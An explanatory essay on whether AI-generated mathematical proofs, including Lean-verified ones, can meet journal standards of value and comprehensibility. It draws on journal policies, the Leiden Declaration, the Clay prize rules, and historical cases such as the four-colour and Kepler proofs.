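# Whether AI-generated mathematical proofs can meet journal standards of value and comprehensibility, not just correctness

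## What journals judge in a proof, and what a Lean proof is

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement by deduction from axioms or from results already proved. Mathematicians publish proofs in journals, where editors decide which papers to accept with advice from outside experts called referees. AI systems now write proofs too, in large numbers. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together in October 2026, and that around 45% of them came with some code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A proof counts as AI-generated when an AI system found and wrote its main argument, even if people changed it afterwards. Many such proofs are correct, but journals have never published a proof for that reason alone.

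### Four tests that a proof can pass or fail

A proof is *correct* when every step follows and it proves the theorem the author announced. It is *replicable* when other people can repeat the check and reach the same conclusion, either by rerunning a checking program or by working through the argument themselves. Its *value* is what editors and referees judge beyond correctness, namely whether the result is new, whether it matters, and whether the argument contains ideas others can use. Its *comprehensibility* is how well a competent mathematician can follow the argument and say why it works.

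All four appear, in slightly different words, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). A working group drafted it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration lists among the characteristic values of mathematics that proofs give both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true, that anyone can in principle verify an argument independently, and that mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.

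A small theorem is enough to show how the tests differ. The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4². The usual proof is by induction, which means proving the claim for n = 1 and then proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. For n = 1, the sum is 1, which is 1². Now suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the new total is n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². This proof is complete, and anyone who remembers school algebra can check it.

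But someone could check every line of the induction and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. The induction also requires guessing the answer, n², beforehand, and doesn't show where the guess comes from. A picture made of dots shows that the odd numbers are the sizes of the layers of a growing square. Three dots placed in an L around a single dot make a 2 by 2 square, five more around that make a 3 by 3 square, and seven more make a 4 by 4 square. Adding a layer to an n by n square takes n dots along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, which is 2n + 1, the next odd number. Someone who sees this can explain the theorem to a child and try the same idea on a cube. The layers of a growing cube have 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, which add up to 64, or 4³.

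The two proofs differ only in degree, since the 2n + 1 in the algebra is the L-shaped layer in the picture, and a practised reader will see that. Still, the induction mainly certifies that the theorem is true, while the picture shows why. Both proofs are correct, replicable and comprehensible, but no research journal would take either. They fail on value because mathematicians have known the result since antiquity.

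### What a referee does

*Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on a sociologist's interviews with 87 editors of mathematics journals and 8 employees of publishers. It reports that top journals began splitting peer review into two stages in the early 2000s. An editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the result would deserve publication if the proofs were right. One editor expects this to take one to five minutes. Only after a favourable answer does the editor ask someone else, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs. At some journals, a paper that reaches this second stage has an 80 to 90% chance of acceptance. One editor said that most rejected papers fail "because they're not interesting enough", rather than because of mistakes. The interviews lean toward prestigious journals, since 70 of the 111 journals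 the editors had worked for ranked in the top quarter of the field. Similar priorities appear outside pure mathematics in the Annals of Statistics' *Guidelines for referees*, which put interest, importance and novelty first among the criteria.

In a companion article, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), Greiffenhagen reports that a referee spends eight to ten hours checking a typical paper, and one interviewee called 50 hours "not unusual". Because checking takes so much work, most editors ask for only one report. Referees look for the places where the real difficulty must lie, work hard on those, and skip much of what looks routine; hardly any read line by line. One referee started a 70-page paper at page 37 because he or she had thought about the problem before and knew where the trouble would be. Editors hold the author ultimately responsible for correctness, and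 they think a referee's approval makes a result more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it.

Referees rarely find a fatal error in a paper. Far more often, they write that they cannot follow some step and ask the author to fill the gap, which the author can usually do. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2), he kept emailing questions that Wiles answered without trouble, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Wiles later repaired it.

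Katz found the flaw by trying to understand the argument. People check proofs this way, and a referee who cannot follow a step cannot vouch for it. So by asking referees whether a paper was correct, journals could also get some assurance that at least one outsider had understood the hard parts. They had little reason to make comprehensibility a separate condition.

### Formal proofs, Lean and its kernel

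Referees read *informal* proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose. These proofs leave out routine steps, because a proof with every step spelled out would be too long for anyone to take in. A *formal* proof is written in a computer language with fixed rules and includes enough detail for a program to check every step.

Lean is both such a language and the program that does the checking. It is the best known of the current *proof assistants*, and the one that most AI-generated mathematics uses. According to Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura first built it at Microsoft Research to certify that software has no bugs, and the same technology turned out to work for theorems. The user writes a proof piece by piece, and Lean either accepts each piece or reports an error, until nothing remains to prove. The theorem about odd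 numbers, with its induction proof, comes out like this:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. In the statement, `Finset.range n` stands for the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so 2i + 1 runs through the first n odd numbers. The `zero` line proves the starting case, n = 0, where there is nothing to add. The last line proves the step from n to n + 1. It splits off the last odd number, replaces the rest of the sum with n², and uses `ring` to confirm that n² + 2n + 1 equals (n + 1)². The proof doesn't use the L-shaped layers, but that argument could be formalized too, and Lean would certify the theorem just the same.

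Commands such as `ring` are *tactics*, small programs that fill in the tedious parts of a proof. Tactics can have bugs, but these are mostly harmless because each tactic has to produce a full proof in a minimal core language, which a small separate program, the *kernel*, then checks. If `ring` gets its algebra wrong, the kernel rejects the result. Lean's developers write that the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms", meaning proofs in the core language. They keep that language simple enough for other people to write independent kernels, which lowers the risk that one programmer's mistake lets a false theorem through.

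Trust in the proof therefore rests on the kernel, and a mathematician need not read the proof. But someone still has to read the first two lines above and agree that they express the theorem about odd numbers, because the kernel cannot check *statement fidelity*, which is whether the theorem in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the developers' *Lean Language Reference*, gives the same warning.

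The code above is about as readable as Lean gets. Real formal proofs rely on Mathlib, a large shared library of results already proved in Lean, so that nobody has to start from the axioms. Kontorovich's mathematician friends complain that they look up their own specialty in Mathlib and understand nothing. The reply is that Mathlib was meant only to be comprehensive and able to grow, never to teach.

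### How an AI system writes a proof

Most of these systems are built around a large language model. Kontorovich describes a language model as a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. When the text is a mathematical argument, the result is an informal proof.

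Such a proof carries no certificate of correctness. Kontorovich calculates that if a proof needs 1,000 independent steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole proof has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 0.004%. This exaggerates the danger, because a system can reread and repair its own draft, and models have become far more reliable since Kontorovich wrote in September 2025. But Kontorovich's deeper worry applies as long as systems make any mistakes. If one paper in a hundred contains a mistake and nothing shows which one, a mathematician who wants to build on the papers has to check all hundred.

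A system can instead write its proof in Lean and use the checker's error messages to revise it until it passes. Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of the company Axiom Math describe one such system, AxiomProver, in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026). Given a problem in ordinary or formal language, AxiomProver tries to produce one file with the formal statement of the problem and another with the formal proof. Ono and Zhang add that Lean files are meant to pass the checker, whereas a paper in natural language is meant to convey ideas to people. They and the paper's other contributors wrote all of its text without AI.

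AI systems have solved hard problems both formally and in prose. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, several reached gold-medal scores, and by Kontorovich's count about half of them worked formally and half in prose.

A system can also produce both kinds of proof for one theorem. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's Codex found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper, translated it into Lean and reviewed one another's work. The one human author chose the questions, selected among the results, read and edited the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked that the main definitions and statements in Lean were the right ones. Lean's kernel checked every step of the paper's own argument except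 comparisons that rest on other people's published results. Neither the kernel's check nor the author's review shows how well other mathematicians can follow the prose.

### What it means to repeat a proof

Mathematicians sometimes talk of "reproducing" a computer's result, and with AI-generated proofs the word can refer to very different activities.

Rerunning the checker is the most mechanical step. Anyone with the Lean files can do it and should get the same verdict, without understanding the mathematics. An ordinary laptop is enough for a short proof, but a long one may need a more powerful machine. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

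A referee follows the argument by hand, which some of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed compared to repeating a laboratory experiment. This takes days, while Lean's checker may take minutes, and one editor estimated that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could get through all the details. But by the end, another person knows how the proof works.

Replicability, as a test of a proof, covers rerunning the checker and following the argument by hand, but not asking the same AI system to find the proof again. The system's choice of words is partly random, so a second run may produce a different proof, or none, and outsiders usually cannot tell how likely success was. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that announcements of AI results often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing power used.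 These omissions make it much harder to judge how capable the system is, but they have no bearing on whether the proof is valid. As Greiffenhagen puts it, a reader of a proof repeats the reasoning and not the discovery, and journals have never asked a human author to discover a theorem twice.

### The question, and three answers

Lean's kernel can certify a proof that no person has followed. Checking a paper used to mean that somebody had understood at least its hard parts, but that no longer holds once an AI system can also write the formal proof. If correctness becomes easy to establish in this way, can an AI-generated proof also be valuable and comprehensible enough to publish?

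One view is that once a machine has checked a proof, referees "need not bother about correctness" and can turn to whether the paper is interesting and new. The quoted phrase is the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn's, from 1991, and appears in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025). Tao argues that a proof no human can properly explain is still incomplete, even if it has been formally verified, and that journals should not publish it. Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026). They argue that a proof need not be formalizable to serve its purpose in mathematics, and that being formalizable is not enough, so a supply of formally correct proofs is not by itself a contribution to the subject.

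## What journals' written rules say about computers and AI

Journals had to deal with proofs that nobody could check by hand decades before language models could write proofs. The best-known written rule on such proofs grew out of the difficult case of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The proof of the four-colour theorem had already raised most of the same problems.

### The four-colour theorem

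Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved this theorem in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They drew up a list of small clusters of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that no cluster on the list can appear in a smallest five-colour map, so no such map exists. The simplest example of such a cluster is a region with three neighbours. Merging the region into one of its neighbours gives a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. When the region is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the region itself, so four colours are enough for the original map too.

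The clusters on the real list are much larger, and the published version had 1,482. The computer worked through the possible colourings around each cluster. Appel and Haken proved by hand, using 487 rules, that the list was complete.

Appel and Haken sent their proof of the four color theorem to the Illinois Journal of Mathematics, partly because they wanted to be able to suggest referees. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, refereed the computer part, and Jean Mayer in France refereed the hand part. Appel spent much of a sabbatical there going through the argument with Mayer step by step. The journal published the proof in December 1977, with 450 pages of extra diagrams and explanations on microfiche. It had no special rule for computers and apparently didn't need one, since it could find referees who knew the problem almost as well as Appel and Haken did.

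Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, who found a shorter proof in the 1990s, gave two reasons why doubts persisted. Nobody could verify the computer part by hand, and the part people were supposed to check by hand was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, no one had independently checked all of it. Their proof needs only 633 clusters and 32 rules, and anyone can rerun it on a home computer in a few hours.

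Rerunning a program is weak evidence, though. In *Formal Proof*, a 2008 article, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier points out that it cannot reveal programmer mistakes, the most common cause of "computer" error. In 2000 his group set out to prove formally that part of the newer program worked as intended. They succeeded, but then had to check that they had stated "works as intended" correctly. They could do that only by formalizing the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq.

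The mathematician Ian Stewart had a different complaint, that the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Haken seems to have thought that people needed something other than the full logical proof. In a 1978 lecture quoted in Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he distinguished the proof, a chain of elementary logical steps, from the demonstration that a person reads. He said the computer could have printed the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

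Gonthier gained some understanding from formalizing. Having to spell out every step forced the group to look for symmetries and simplifications, and they found some new mathematics that way. But it was the people writing the formal proof who gained this understanding, and when an AI system writes the Lean code, nobody has to do that work.

### Kepler's conjecture and its exhausted referees

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers make with oranges, which fills about 74% of space. In August 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof. It cuts space into cells, which reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. A computer then lists every pattern of neighbours that a counterexample could have, and further calculations rule the patterns out one at a time.

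Robert MacPherson, an editor of the Annals of Mathematics, invited Hales to submit the proof despite some unease about the computing. *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006) describes the review. MacPherson appointed twelve referees, where most journals use between one and three. The code, inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes, far too much to read, so the referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the logic of the programs. Their seminars lasted whole academic years. In July 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they had found no errors and were 99% certain that the proof was sound.

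That wasn't enough, because most mathematicians already believed the conjecture and wanted a proof to remove the remaining doubt. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees couldn't certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". He added that a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. Hales and Ferguson had submitted five papers, about 250 pages in total, with notation that varied from one to the next, and had declined to spend another year rewriting them. It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the code and how much from the prose, but MacPherson evidently thought the prose mattered.

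The editors of the Annals at first planned to print a note warning readers that parts of the proof of the Kepler conjecture were impossible to check. The proof appeared in 2005, and in full in 2006, though the referees had not fully certified it. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the Annals issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs at the same time.

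By then Hales had begun a project to replace the referees' judgment with a formal proof. Hales says the project grew out of frustration and was an attempt to bypass them. A large group, centred on Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, finished the work in 2014, after an estimated 20 work years. The proof is about half a million lines long, and its hardest calculation takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published it, and the journal's publisher, Cambridge University Press, wrote in *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* that it "completely resolves" whether the proof is valid.

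The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture verified the theorem but not the original 1998 proof. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they formalized a rewritten version. They corrected hundreds of small errors in the process. The most significant error was in the original proof's most technical estimate, and Hales had to publish a correction.

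The group classified the patterns of neighbours in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and did nearly everything else in another, HOL Light. Somebody had to translate the statement of the classification from Isabelle to HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light part assumes the translated statement without proving it. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project. A reader of the final theorem would never notice that the proof depends on the translation being faithful.

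Forum of Mathematics, Pi still used a referee for Hales's verification. The anonymous referee checked every part of it, including the longest calculations, though this was a far more manageable job than the twelve referees at the Annals had.

### The Annals statement on computer-assisted proofs

The policy still stands on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, and it takes up only three short paragraphs.

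The Annals policy opens with a condition on value. The journal will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. The editors don't define the phrase, and every Annals paper is supposed to be important, so it is unclear how much higher the bar is. Read literally, this condition excludes a computer-assisted proof of a merely good theorem, however reliable the computing. That makes sense as a way to ration effort, given how much work twelve people had just put into checking the proof of Kepler's conjecture.

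The editors then divide the proof into two parts. The human part reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check it for correctness "in the traditional manner". Referees might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against mistakes. The editors give examples of such safeguards.

The editors mention interval arithmetic, which deals with rounding. A computer that stores 1/3 as 0.333 and multiplies it by 3 gets 0.999 instead of 1. With interval arithmetic, the program records only that 1/3 lies between 0.333 and 0.334, and concludes that three times 1/3 lies between 0.999 and 1.002. This answer is less precise but certainly true, and it is enough to prove that the result is less than 1.01. Hales learned in 1993 that the technique could prove inequalities reliably, which is partly why he decided to put all available effort into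 the Kepler conjecture. The editors also mention redundant calculations and consistency checks. Hales and Ferguson had done something similar, writing separate versions of their programs and comparing the results.

The last safeguard is "surveyable" code, which the editors define as code that an interested person can readily check "is essentially operating as claimed". Philosophers had already asked whether the proof of the four-colour theorem, which no mathematician has surveyed in full, is a proof at all. The editors ask only that people be able to survey the code, and someone who has checked that it works may still not understand why the theorem is true.

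The Annals prints the human part of a computer-assisted proof and keeps the code, its output and "documentation necessary to understand it" on the journal's website. Anyone can then try to rerun the calculation, which is one of the two kinds of replicability.

These rules fit AI-generated proofs badly. If an AI system writes an ordinary prose proof with no calculation behind it, the proof has no computer part in the editors' sense. The whole argument then counts as the human part, and referees check it in the traditional manner even though no human wrote it. If the proof exists only in Lean, referees have nothing to check in the traditional manner and the journal has nothing to print.

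A paper with both a readable argument and a Lean proof comes closest to what the editors had in mind. Lean's kernel is arguably a better safeguard than any on their list, and it is small enough for a person to read through. The list only gives examples, so an editor could add the kernel to it. But the statement doesn't mention proof assistants, and it relaxes the checking only for the calculations, so a referee still needs to check the argument that leads up to them.

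### Journals' rules on AI

The *Annals of Mathematics* has a separate policy on AI in its current *Submission Guidelines*. Every manuscript must include a declaration of AI use. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should describe the contribution and specify where it appears in the paper. AI agents cannot be authors, and the human authors must take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and the accuracy of its citations.

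The policy sets no limit on how much an AI system may contribute, so a paper would still be eligible if its author declared that the machine found and wrote the entire proof. The requirement to say where the AI contributed helps referees decide which pages to check most carefully and helps readers assign credit, but it does little to establish whether the author understands those pages. An author who trusts Lean's kernel can honestly take responsibility for the correctness of an argument without being able to follow it. Describing an idea requires some understanding of it, but an author can also copy the description from the AI system.

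The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the AI rules for the society's journals, last updated in November 2025. They are similar to the Annals' rules but more detailed. Authors must declare any use of AI, including in "constructing or verifying proofs", name the tool, and describe what it did. They must also declare ordinary mathematical software if they used it for substantial parts of the work, which would presumably cover a Lean check. AI tools cannot be authors, because nobody can hold them accountable for the work.

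Two of the society's rules have no counterpart in the Annals' guidelines. Authors are responsible for checking the article's accuracy before they submit it, which is a little stronger than accepting the blame afterwards, although the society doesn't specify whether a machine may do the checking. The journal's editor and the society together also have the final say on whether a particular use of AI was appropriate, so an editor who thinks an author has merely forwarded a machine's output can refuse the paper on that ground.

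The society is much stricter with referees. They may not use AI to review a paper, and uploading a manuscript to an AI tool for review is misconduct. Once the report is finished, a referee may use AI to polish its wording, but must declare this. Rerunning a Lean file on a home computer doesn't seem to break the ban, because the society elsewhere treats mathematical software as separate from AI tools, but asking a chatbot to explain the proof probably would.

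According to its *AI-Policy for Authors*, De Gruyter Brill, which publishes the old and prestigious Crelle's Journal, doesn't accept papers "generated by" AI, mainly because AI tools cannot take responsibility for them. It does accept research that used AI if the authors disclose it.

It is unclear whether the company would accept a paper that a person wrote about a proof that a machine found. The company bases its rule on responsibility, which suggests that a human author who answers for everything would be enough. But a human author can answer for a machine-written paper just as well, and the company refuses those. The Annals gives the same reason for a weaker rule, which only bars AI systems from being authors.

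### The Leiden Declaration's advice to publishers

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, is not binding, but some of its advice for mathematical organizations goes further than any of the journals' rules.

Its working group wants professional societies to take the lead on publishing and reviewing policies, including those on disclosure, attribution and authorship. It also wants results from automated techniques to meet standards that address the particular risks of those techniques. It lists four possible requirements: human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produced, formal verification "when appropriate", cross-checks between theory and computation, and review by outsiders before submission.

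The first item on that list is the only proposal in any of these publishing guidelines that a paper must make a machine's argument intelligible. The proposal is cautious. The working group writes that the standards "might include" these measures and joins them with "or", so a journal could follow the advice by requiring formal verification and never asking for an explanation. A "human description" could also mean different things. A person might write it after working through the proof, which would show that somebody had understood the argument, or might only approve a summary by the system that found the proof, which would not.

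The working group doesn't regard formal verification as a complete answer. It warns that automated techniques can produce plausible but wrong arguments in formal work as well as in prose, because errors can enter in the translation between the human version of a concept and the computer's. The proof of Kepler's conjecture had this weakness.

The working group also says organizations should demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Press releases and blog posts can support publication but not replace it. Authors should make their referees' work easier by disclosing their tools, giving precise references, and supplying formal proofs where feasible. So the group sees a Lean proof as something to give the referee along with the paper.

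Another recommendation is that professional organizations prepare to become involved if somebody claims a major result by unconventional means. Three months after this advice appeared, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The announcement raised the question of involvement for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set aside seven million dollars in prizes for solving major mathematical problems.

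### The Clay prize rules

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. It isn't a journal, but its rules show how a major institution defines when a result counts as established. The current version, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), is dated 26 September 2018.

A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with named editors and a review process that, in the institute's opinion, ensures that appropriate experts have verified the paper. At least two years must then pass, during which the solution must survive rigorous examination and achieve "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". If it does, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it in detail. The two years start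 at publication, not at the announcement, so a proof published in a journal in December 2026 could not win before December 2028.

The institute may judge general acceptance from publications by independent researchers, conferences, awards, and anything else that indicates consensus. It doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly or look at supplementary material from the author, so nobody can win the prize by sending it a Lean file.

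The rules make one exception, which lets the institute relax the publication conditions, including refereeing, if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. A successful Lean check would presumably influence that advice. The two-year wait and the requirement of general acceptance would still apply.

The rules don't mention comprehensibility or use the word "understanding", and the evidence that the institute lists is all outwardly visible. Mathematicians could accept a theorem because Lean had checked it, then write hundreds of papers that use it, without anyone being able to explain the proof. By the letter of the rules, this might count as general acceptance.

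The Clay Mathematics Institute's recent statements make that reading hard to defend. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled". It hoped for waves of new human understanding as people analysed the work, and described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried".

By December there was a second case, a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and said the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but held that their principles, which concern correctness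 and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid.

The word *required* is important because a machine had already certified the proof, yet the institute treated the main work as still to come. The statement doesn't amend the rules, and the institute hasn't explained how it would measure understanding. But the rules give the institute sole discretion over what general acceptance means, so its interpretation will decide who gets the money.

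### What the rules ask for and what they leave to referees

Correctness is the only one of the four tests that appears in all these documents. The journals hold authors responsible for it and ask referees to check it. The Clay Mathematics Institute also relies on scrutiny by the rest of the mathematical community.

The Annals requires computer-assisted proofs to be submitted with their code, its documentation and its output, and the Leiden Declaration calls for open data and software. Both help people replicate a result by rerunning the check, but no journal rule guarantees that other people can follow the argument by hand, because referees have always found that out by trying to follow it themselves.

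Journals leave judgments of value almost entirely to editors and referees. The one written condition is "exceptionally important", which the Annals statement applies only to computer-assisted proofs. The Annals' AI policy doesn't include it. An AI-generated proof in plain prose therefore seems to face the journal's ordinary standard, while a proof that people devised and a computer finished must also meet this condition. The editors may not have intended this difference, since the two rules come from different decades. The Clay institute doesn't need a test of value because it judged the problems' value when it chose them.

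None of the journals' rules requires an AI-generated argument to be comprehensible. The Annals' request for surveyability applies to code. The Leiden working group presents human descriptions as an option. The Clay institute does describe understanding as required, but in a news item about a prize.

None of these bodies accepts a Lean check in place of refereeing. The Annals comes closest, by excusing referees from reading every line of a calculation. The Clay institute's exception would replace one group of experts with another. None of these rules forbids or encourages relying on Lean for correctness.

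None of these journals requires authors to show that they can explain the proof, either. Gamburd observes that publishing a result used to announce it, identify who had contributed to it, and also demonstrate that they understood it. The new AI policies cover contribution thoroughly, through declarations and the ban on AI authors, but they don't address understanding, perhaps because for centuries nobody could produce a deep proof without it.

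Until recently, an author who didn't understand the proof would have been stuck when a referee asked for a missing step. Now the author can pass the question to the AI system and send back its answer. The Annals' policy apparently allows this if the author declares it.

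## The view that a machine-checked proof settles correctness and leaves referees to judge interest

None of the journals' rules lets a Lean check stand in for a referee, though some mathematicians have wanted that for decades.

### Voevodsky's hope

The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky worked on new foundations for mathematics that would suit proof assistants. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, quotes a 2018 address in which André Joyal described what Voevodsky hoped would come of this work. Mathematicians would write their papers with a proof assistant and submit each proof with its verification, so the referee would no longer check the proof. Joyal said "his job would be to decide if the result is interesting or not", and called this "a better kind of thing to do". He also expected journals to publish faster.

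*Papers with computer-checked proofs* makes the point about speed more bluntly. Referees who are checking proofs, or stalling to look as if they might be, delay papers at random and often for a long time, so authors who need publications have a direct incentive to lighten the referee's load.

In the early 2020s Thomas Bloom proved that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains finitely many whose reciprocals add up to exactly 1, as those of 2, 3 and 6 do. Within a few months, while the paper was still under review, he and Bhavik Mehta verified the proof in Lean. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought this was the first serious mainstream result that "doesn't have to be checked by a referee". The check doesn't seem to have sped up publication, since Bloom's article had not yet appeared when *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) described the case. A 2022 special issue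 on formal proofs in another journal came closer to Voevodsky's idea. Its referees commented on the exposition and the quality of the results, and sometimes corrected the definitions, but otherwise relied on the code compiling.

Voevodsky's proposal would have a referee judge a paper's importance and a proof assistant check its correctness. Top journals already judge these in separate stages, so the proposal is less radical than it sounds. But the person who checks the proofs also writes to the author to ask what a step means, which a proof assistant doesn't do.

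### A hundred papers a day

AI systems have made this view more urgent, and Kontorovich made the best-known argument for it in 2025. He compares two hypothetical systems. The first writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are entirely correct and one contains a subtle mistake. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 papers and might still miss the bad one. The second writes ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. If he could read the formal statements well enough to confirm that they mean what he wants, he would use this system enthusiastically, and he calls its slow pace "a feature, not a bug".

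People make mistakes too, and 99% may well be better than the published literature, but Kontorovich argues that readers have ways of telling which human papers to trust. They notice how well the author writes, whether the author uses techniques in standard ways, and how carefully the proof handles awkward cases. He says these signals let experts recognise a brilliant proof by an unknown mathematician, such as Yitang Zhang's proof of his theorem on gaps between primes. If 100 papers a day come from one source in one style, the signals no longer separate good papers from bad, and every paper deserves the same suspicion. Kontorovich also quotes Kevin Buzzard, who feels less inclined to read a paper carefully when its writer was aiming for what is plausible instead of what they believed to be true.

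This reply is convincing for a system that is right 99% of the time. But Kontorovich also holds that a system with 99.999% accuracy would be unusable, because any error rate above zero defeats the purpose. At 100 papers a day, such a system would produce a wrong paper about once every 2.7 years. Probably no journal does as well, yet mathematicians build on published papers all the time. A record that good would be a reason for trust, just as a careful author's reputation is. So the argument supports formal proof when mistakes are fairly common and hard to spot, as they were in 2025, and it weakens as systems improve.

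Formal proof also now takes much less work than Kontorovich assumed. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs that ran to millions of lines, so hardly anyone has to choose between a quick prose proof and a slow formal one. If an author can get a machine-checked proof with almost no extra work, a journal might as well ask for it.

Kontorovich's larger hope is that certified results would let mathematicians use one another's theorems the way engineers use standard parts. In graduate school, the only result he could quote without having worked through it was Deligne's proof of the Weil conjectures. He had to know everything else from the ground up, which he compares to an engineer having to mine the metal for every part. If a formal statement specified exactly what a theorem assumes and guarantees, mathematicians could use the theorem without knowing how its proof works.

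While formalizing results about prime numbers, Kontorovich needed the fact that the Riemann zeta function is at least 1 in size near a certain point, which any expert would see at once from a theorem already in Mathlib. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found a long formal proof that even an expert in Lean could barely follow. Kontorovich didn't mind, because Lean accepted it and he could move on. He lost no understanding by using it, because he already knew why the fact was true. If nobody can explain why a new theorem is true, an unreadable proof leaves mathematicians without that understanding.

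Building on a result can also mean reusing parts of its proof. In a passage that appears in *Canonization and the Overhang* (2026), Kontorovich calls turning a one-off formal proof into library mathematics that fits with everything else "extremely difficult and time-consuming". This work often changes the definitions and sometimes the statement. So a correct Lean file might be usable as a whole but nearly useless as a source of parts for other proofs.

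### Riehl's proposal and the double standard

Kontorovich wants formal proofs because they would give him results he can use. Emily Riehl, a category theorist, wants them to guard against the flood of plausible but wrong proofs. In *Discussion*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, Buzzard (2025) posted a slide from one of Riehl's talks that proposes not to count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it meets certain conditions. As Blanchard (2025) paraphrases them in *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, the definitions, theorems and proofs must be formal, a text in natural language must accompany them, and human referees must vet all of it.

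Like Voevodsky, Riehl therefore makes the machine check necessary, but she still expects people to read the proof. Under her proposal, AI-generated proofs would have to meet a stricter standard than journals set for human ones, and in the thread Buzzard started, the mathematician Timothy Chow worried about a double standard. His first thought was that an argument's origin shouldn't matter if people have properly vetted it.

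Riehl replied that the higher standard was deliberate. She argued that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears on the page, because the author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Matteo Capucci, replying to Blanchard, added that a human author has years of training and stakes a reputation on the paper, while a machine has no such training or reputation and writes too much for anyone to check by hand. These are good reasons to treat the same written proof differently depending on who wrote it. They also imply that the difference should shrink as formal proof gets easier, and Capucci expects journals to eventually ask everybody for formal proofs.

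Chow partly came round for a tactical reason. Most mathematicians saw no value in proof assistants, but they loathed proofs by chatbots and might accept proof assistants as a remedy.

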